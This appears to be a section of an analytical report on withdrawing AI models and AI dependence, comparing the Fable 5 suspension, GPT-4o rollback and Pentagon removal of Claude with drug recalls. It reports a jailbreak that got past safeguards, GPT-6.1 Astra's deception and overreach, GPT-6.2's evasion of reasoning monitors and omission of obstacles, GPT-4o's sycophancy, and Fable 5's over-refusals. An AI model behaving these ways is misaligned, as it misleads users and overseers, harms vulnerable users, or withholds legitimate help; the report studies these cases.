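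Export controls have been hard to apply to published weights. A US rule issued in January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted any weights that a developer had published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The exemption made sense because export controls can't keep weights in the country once they are public, but it also let developers avoid the restriction by publishing their weights. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025.

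On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not network access to models that stay on the provider's computers. The controls would thus apply to releases that a provider can't take back and exempt access that it can. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. No later rule can recall models already released for download, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

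It is uncertain whether China will restrict open releases. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the draft export controls as routine trade management that isn't aimed at any country. Two months before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping had called for both in the same speech in July.

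Few companies can train the largest open models, and most of them are in two countries, which should make it easier to reach an agreement on testing before release. Having few producers also helped the Montreal Protocol, but its members could tighten weak limits later by cutting future production of CFCs. If one country's lenient rules allowed a model's weights to be released, people everywhere else could keep using them indefinitely, even if the rules were later tightened.

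## How fast can a hosted model be withdrawn?

A provider that keeps a model's weights private can end all use of the model within hours. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on the same evening it received a government order. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of the model behind ChatGPT. In both cases, somebody had noticed a problem within about three days of release. People rarely noticed problems that soon with the drugs and goods in earlier sections.

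### How a provider switches a model off

When someone uses a hosted model, their app sends their text and the model's name to the provider over the internet. A program there passes the request to computers that hold the model's weights, then sends back the answer. To withdraw the model, the provider changes this program so that requests for that model get an error message or go to a different one. Users don't have to return, delete or install anything, because they never had a copy.

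The provider can also withdraw part of what a model does. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses, blocking certain kinds. Or it can roll the model back to an earlier version, if it has kept one.

If a company's software calls a withdrawn model by name, it gets errors until somebody changes the name. If the provider silently reroutes the requests to another model instead, the software keeps running but may behave in ways the company has never tested.

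### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive computer security work.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.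 *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's own, the software developer Simon Willison recorded when he lost access to the model. He still had access at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that greeted the model about once a minute, and at 9:59 pm the script got an error, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Willison's access ended between two greetings about a minute apart, so most of the time since the directive was presumably spent reading it and deciding how to comply.

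The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) explains that officials feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to misuse the models. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

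Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one particular behaviour rather than a whole range, as a universal jailbreak would. Before the launch, the American and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that probably no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

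On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer.

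Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. This leaves a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique had only got into this margin.

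Such a margin can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that 100 of every million programming requests are attempted attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab also returned to the market with restrictions, but only after more than a year. If the suspension of Fable 5 was a mistake, as Anthropic maintains, it did much less harm than the 30-year withdrawal of the nausea drug Bendectin. A provider that has kept the weights can restore a hosted model almost as quickly as it removed it.

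### What the customers lost

Most customers probably lost little, because few could have come to depend on a three-day-old model. The error message in Willison's log contained an instruction to use Opus 4.8, and developers could switch by changing the model name in their programs. GPT-4o and the Claude models in use at the Pentagon were harder to replace because people had built habits or systems around them.

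Losing access mattered more for the organisations with Mythos 5, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding software weaknesses. Attackers had no reason to pause while these defenders were without it. However, the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier version that selected partners had used since April.

After Fable 5 returned, some users also complained that it now refused basic questions about biology and restricted more programming tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

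The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it didn't know which users were foreign nationals. Similarly, a carmaker that can't tell which airbags are faulty may have to recall them all. The Greenberg Traurig law firm's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would help limit the next withdrawal to the people an order covers, but every user would have to prove their identity to the developer.

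Customers may move away from models that a government can switch off. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that other countries will respond by developing their own models or turning to less restrictive suppliers. Some will presumably choose open-weight models, which no government can withdraw.

### The same capability elsewhere

During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same weaknesses as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. So anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done could have used another product throughout those 19 days.

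Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but others could repeat such a test. The government also lifted its controls once a classifier blocked that one technique, which suggests that officials were not withholding a more serious finding.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. If someone had found a universal jailbreak, suspending Fable 5 would have denied them abilities that no weaker model could supply. That benefit would have lasted until competitors caught up, which even open models now tend to do within months.

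Regulators met a similar problem when the slimming drug fenfluramine was withdrawn but the closely related drug benfluorex stayed on sale. With AI, there are more substitutes, and some of their makers are outside the jurisdiction of the government ordering the withdrawal.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

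- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth** is the number of different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain is the marginal risk that defenders of open models want regulators to consider. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on it. A scale agreed in advance would help governments decide when to act, but the companies drafting this scale make or sell the models in question, so governments would be wise to check the scores themselves.

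### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

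According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a ChatGPT model update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, about five days after the release began.

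Like the drug companies, OpenAI acted before it could fully explain the harm. In an early assessment published after the rollback, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together made the model sycophantic. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It did not need to know any of this to restore a version it had already used without such trouble.

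Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The trial had little chance of finding the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. The calculations in the section on caution assumed that a trial with enough users would reveal a harm, but that is true only if someone is looking for the harm or it is obvious.

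### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so its cancellation in September 2026 was not a withdrawal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal broke the news. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them.

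News reports differed on whether the decision was final. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said OpenAI had chosen not to release the model.

The names are also easy to confuse. The praise for "the Astra model" that Ray quotes comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the previous model, which customers could already use. In October the company published a safety report on a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. That document, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), supplements the report on GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model. The next Astra to reach customers was GPT-6.2, which OpenAI announced in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

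Cancelling a model before its release was the least disruptive correction in this section. Customers lost nothing they were using, and the public had no outputs to worry about. But the decision covered only public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use by staff and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. A model that fails at the public release stage may already have been used in research and by staff.

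The replacement had related faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new model. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI evidently judged these faults tolerable, although they are similar to the deception that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

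Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it. A company deciding alone may decide differently when a competitor is ahead. The Fable 5 order shows that giving the decision to a government doesn't solve the problem either if the government gives no details of its reasons.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

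Switching off a hosted model stops new answers but doesn't undo the old ones. A person whom ChatGPT encouraged to go hungry in April 2025 could still reread or remember the conversation after the rollback. The provider may at least be able to find such people. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could use such records to warn users about a dangerous answer, as carmakers write to registered owners, though it would have to search many private conversations.

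Code that a model has written also keeps working after the model is withdrawn. If Fable 5 had tended to write insecure programs, customers would have had to find and fix them one at a time. This could be harder than replacing a car part, because car parts are numbered and programmers often don't record which model wrote which lines. Someone who had used the model to find a weakness in another company's software could also still exploit it until that company fixed it.

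Other developers may have distilled the withdrawn model by training their own on its answers. The new model runs without the old one, so if its developer publishes the weights, part of the withdrawn model's ability can't be recalled. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. Such protections can limit how many answers a competitor collects, but they can't retrieve the ones it already has.

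Theft of the weights would be worse, because a provider can switch off only the copies it controls. A thief could keep running the model after everyone else had lost access, and without the classifiers, which run on the provider's computers. If the thief shared the files, the model would be as hard to recall as Meta's leaked LLaMA.

### Why it took days and not years

| | From release to detection | From detection to withdrawal |
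|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | about 3 days | about 2 days |
| Fable 5 | 3 days at most | under 5 hours from the government's order |
| Median drug launched after 1960 | 4 years | 3 years |

AI providers can withdraw models faster than drug companies have withdrawn drugs, but only partly because of their technology. Drug companies can also act fast once they decide to, as Grünenthal did with thalidomide and Merck with rofecoxib. Most of the difference comes from how soon people recognised the problem and agreed that it required action.

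These two AI faults were easy to recognise because anyone could see flattery in a single conversation, and researchers could repeat a jailbreak on demand. Nobody had to follow thousands of users for years or compare them with non-users. The cases also have the same selection problem as the studies of withdrawn drugs.

Even a short delay can expose a lot of people when a model is popular. If 100 million people use a faulty model every day for the five days before a rollback is finished, their exposure adds up to about 1.4 million user-years. The imaginary drug in the section on withdrawals, with 500,000 users, would need almost three years to reach the same total. At the drug's rate of one injury per 5,000 user-years, the model would injure about 270 people in those five days.

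A harm like rofecoxib's, a slight increase in a common illness, would probably go unnoticed for much longer. For instance, a chatbot might make people with depression a little less likely to see a doctor, without any single conversation looking wrong. To detect this, researchers would have to compare large groups of users and non-users.

Frequent updates would make this research harder. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, or roughly one every two months. The bowel disease that practolol caused took about four years to appear. At OpenAI's pace, a harm that took as long to appear would show up more than twenty versions later. Researchers would have to work out which version had caused it before anyone knew whether switching off the current version would help.

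## Does integration into institutions and infrastructure make AI hard to remove?

Integration makes AI slower to remove, but how much slower depends on what replaces it. Engineers can swap one model for another in minutes, but the Pentagon needed about seven months in 2026 to replace Anthropic's Claude with models from other companies. Going back to working without AI is probably harder still, because it requires people who can do the work unaided.

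| Task | What has to change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | A setting in the software, and users' habits | Another model that does the job |
| Replacing a supplier | Contracts, security approvals, and software built around the old model | A rival with a comparable model and enough computers to run it |
| Doing without AI | Staffing, procedures and deadlines | Enough people who still have the skills |

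### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users may resist even a swap between two models from the same company. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery it had corrected that April, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset, although they could keep typing in the same window. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did.

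OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the figure also understates its popularity among them. If one user in 20 subscribes, 0.1% of all users is 2% of subscribers.

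In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had come to treat it as a companion. Lai also found that taking away users' choice of model turned individual complaints into a collective protest.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months but didn't prevent it. A delay like that matters most when users are attached to the fault itself. Patients who took rofecoxib didn't value its side effects, but some of GPT-4o's defenders valued its warmth, which is hard to separate from the flattery that OpenAI had tried to remove.

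### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Claude sorted and summarised intelligence reports for the American military, including during the war with Iran. It did some of this inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers battlefield data and helps identify targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir replaced an earlier supplier, Google, which withdrew from the original project in 2018 after its employees protested.

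In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for the military's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks until early 2026.

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. Because the order came from a contract dispute, the case can show how fast an institution removes a model once it has decided to, but not how fast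 it notices harm.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. Systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence had priority. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, which were for critical work with "no viable alternative". Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, quotes a contracts lawyer who expected a flurry of exemption requests.

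#### What had grown around the model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But engineers also had to reconnect every piece of software that used Claude, and each replacement had to pass a security review before it could run on a classified network. Users had learned from experience which of Claude's answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

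Air Force Times reported in March that parts of Maven consisted of prompts and automated tasks that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Air Force Times also reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

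Many of those staff didn't want to switch. One contractor called Claude the best model available and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some users put off replacing Claude because they were still building automated tasks with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was reasonable for the agency, since a settlement would have made the work pointless, but a phase-out stalls if every agency waits.

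Contractors had trouble even finding where their systems used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor might use Claude without knowing it, just as companies used Log4j without having heard of it.

#### The moving deadline

Hegseth's original six-month deadline was 27 August. The March memo moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the order was passed down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, which was less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days into the 180. On 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

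Other parts of the military moved sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But the same week, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

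On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the report and puts the delay at about two months. That seems too long, since 5 October is less than six weeks after 27 August. The Pentagon missed its last official deadline by at most six days, and the removal took at most 220 days from Hegseth's announcement.

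#### How complete was it?

The evidence that the removal succeeded comes mainly from the Pentagon. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the change as easy. He said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the restrictions on those systems, which did not allow AI agents or connect to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

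At least one part of the Defense Department kept using Anthropic's models after the ban. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff had approved further supply. Intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run the current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos also ran on older chips. 정 doesn't say whether the NSA had stopped by October.

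Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too long for most of the work. It may have been realistic for a completely new system, but Palantir kept much of Maven and had to replace only the model and what depended on it. Rivals were also eager to help. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban, and by the end of August ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI website (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Asbestos also had substitutes, but its buyers were not ordered to use them.

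The Pentagon came to rely on AI more while it was removing Claude. In March it made Maven a "program of record", which makes the system easier to adopt across the armed forces, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days. Without any AI, the Pentagon would have had to use many more analysts or process far fewer targets.

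Dependence also became an argument for the ban, because an AI model that shuts down does harm only if someone relies on it. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

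### How many organisations depend on AI, and on how few suppliers?

Adoption surveys are a poor measure of dependence, because they count a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that couldn't process insurance claims without AI. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, and it has kept rising. Most of these firms could probably have gone back to their old methods fairly easily, since they had used them two years earlier.

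Software may be harder to separate from AI. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on millions of contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions that American contributors submitted at the end of 2024. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the share is surely higher now. The code would keep running if programmers lost access to AI, but somebody would have to maintain it. If no person has ever understood a program, its owner may need AI to repair it.

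In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in Britain about AI. Three-quarters used it, and outside companies supplied a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their suppliers, the top three model suppliers made up 44% of the answers for models, and the top three cloud companies made up 73% of those for cloud services. But firms rated only 16% of their AI uses as highly important to the business.

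These shares count how often firms named a supplier and don't measure how much work they gave it. They may also miss indirect dependence. Two banks that buy fraud detection from different companies still share a supplier if both companies use the same model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on such dependence.

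Market concentration makes a provider's models harder to replace. The Pentagon was a single customer changing suppliers, but if a leading provider had to withdraw its models, thousands of companies would need replacements in the same week, and its rivals might not have enough computers to serve them all. The NSA's shortage of chips was a small example of this problem, and Takata's competitors had similar trouble supplying enough replacement airbag inflators.

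Changing suppliers also doesn't fix a fault that all the suppliers share. For instance, attackers can hide instructions in a document to mislead a language model that reads it, and no developer has fully solved this. If such a weakness became intolerable, an institution that relied on language models would have to do the same work without them for a while.

### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

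The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to use AI or not, according to the date. The study, in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

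| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive and less motivated when they work without them.

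Critics doubt that three months is long enough for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics carried out 1,382 examinations after adopting AI, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may simply have been tired. The study had no control group of clinics that never adopted AI. The last row of the table also fits the critics' explanation, because the doctors found fewer adenomas after the change even when they had AI. The patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier, in ways the adjustment missed.

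Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study can't show whether doctors lost skill or became less attentive. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover within days of the system's removal, but one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining.

Experiments on learners are more convincing because they randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish secondary-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the disadvantage. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those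 with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test, and the others averaged 67%.

Both experiments measured people failing to learn something, not experts forgetting it. This probably means an institution's ability to do without AI declines slowly at first, as experienced staff retire and people who have never worked unaided replace them. An organisation could pass a test of its manual procedures today and fail the same test in fifteen years, even if no individual had lost any skill.

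### A model of irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out when such losses become permanent. In their model, *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time *t* according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, at a speed set by *α*. People learn only from the work they still do, 1 − *D*, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, at a speed set by *β*.

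In the simplest version, delegation follows

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

Here *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when AI is better than they are (*γ* sets how strongly they respond) and when others delegate too (*δ*). The second effect is a form of increasing returns, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

When *K* is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Which outcome a society reaches depends on its starting levels of skill and delegation. Once *K* reaches 1, the only stable outcome is complete delegation with no remaining skill.

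Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and occasional AI failures. Average human capability fell steeply well before *K* reached 1:

| AI capability (*K*) | Human capability at the end (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. They divide AI scores on four tests by those of human experts, and estimate that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. Every leading model today is past the threshold by this measure, though they accept that such tests may exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

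Nobody has observed the threshold. It follows from the assumptions about learning, forgetting and delegation, and Park and colleagues call it a "model-derived hypothesis". The data they use support it only weakly. They chose *β* separately for each of four fields to match a single measured decline, which almost any curve could fit. For colonoscopy, detection fell by 21% of its earlier level in 12 weeks, which gives *β* = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 a week. If that rate were right and doctors delegated everything, they would lose nearly two-thirds of their ability in a year, which ought to be easy to detect. For education, the model treats the Turkish students' lower scores as forgetting, although the students had probably never learned the material.

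The model's largest dataset is mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores closely with three parameters, but it uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and the data end just as ChatGPT appeared. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the falling scores may have had many other causes.

Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also goes further than their equations support. They say that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But if people stop delegating completely (*D* = 0), the first equation gives a recovery time of about 6.7/*α* from no skill to 0.9, and about 2.2/*α* from 0.5 to 0.9. If the shorter recovery took ten years, the longer one would take about 31.

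People in this model stay dependent on AI mainly because they keep delegating while it is available and better than they are. A government could override that choice, as Hegseth did for one supplier, but it would have to accept worse work for years. The equations may also make relearning look easier than it would be, because a profession with no experts left has nobody to teach beginners.

In the simulations, regular practice helps people keep some of their skill. When they do a fifth of their tasks without AI, their final capability at *K* = 0.9 is 0.31, compared with 0.16 without this rule. That is 92% higher, but they still lose more than two-thirds of their skill.

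Park and colleagues also consider the objection that people who delegate one skill can use the time to improve another. In their simulations, this works until AI becomes good at both. Many lost skills, such as clerks doing long division by hand, aren't worth keeping, but the loss matters where an institution might have to work without AI.

To test the model, researchers would have to take AI away from people who have relied on it and measure how quickly their skills return. This was not possible in the Polish study, because the doctors kept using AI for about half their examinations.

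## What keeps a deployment reversible, and at what cost?

An organisation can reverse a deployment if it can switch the technology off, do the work another way, and find and repair any damage already done. Switching off a hosted model costs little. Most of the cost is in spare staff, second suppliers and good records, which the organisation has to pay for in advance and may never need.

### New technology as an experiment on society

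Some philosophers treat the introduction of any unfamiliar technology as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He took three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, sorted their rules under the ethical principles behind them, and adapted the rules to technology. This gave him 16 conditions:

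- **Avoiding harm.** People first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They then monitor the effects while respecting privacy, remain able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment, and contain the risks as far as is reasonable. They also scale up gradually, avoid locking themselves in, and avoid experiments that undermine resilience.
- **Doing good.** They can reasonably expect some benefit to society, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
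- **Respecting autonomy.** The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice.** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it. Hazards and benefits fall fairly, and someone reverses any harm or, if that is impossible, compensates for it.

Only one condition directly concerns the ability to stop, and it also requires the willingness to stop. The condition on responsibility fills a gap in Collingridge's criteria, which don't specify who corrects a mistake.

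Van de Poel rejected individual informed consent as a general requirement because it would let any one person veto a technology and the information needed for consent may not exist yet. The right to withdraw is also hard to guarantee. A ChatGPT user can close their account, but a patient can't avoid a hospital's AI system if no one there can do the work without it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees may have just as little choice.

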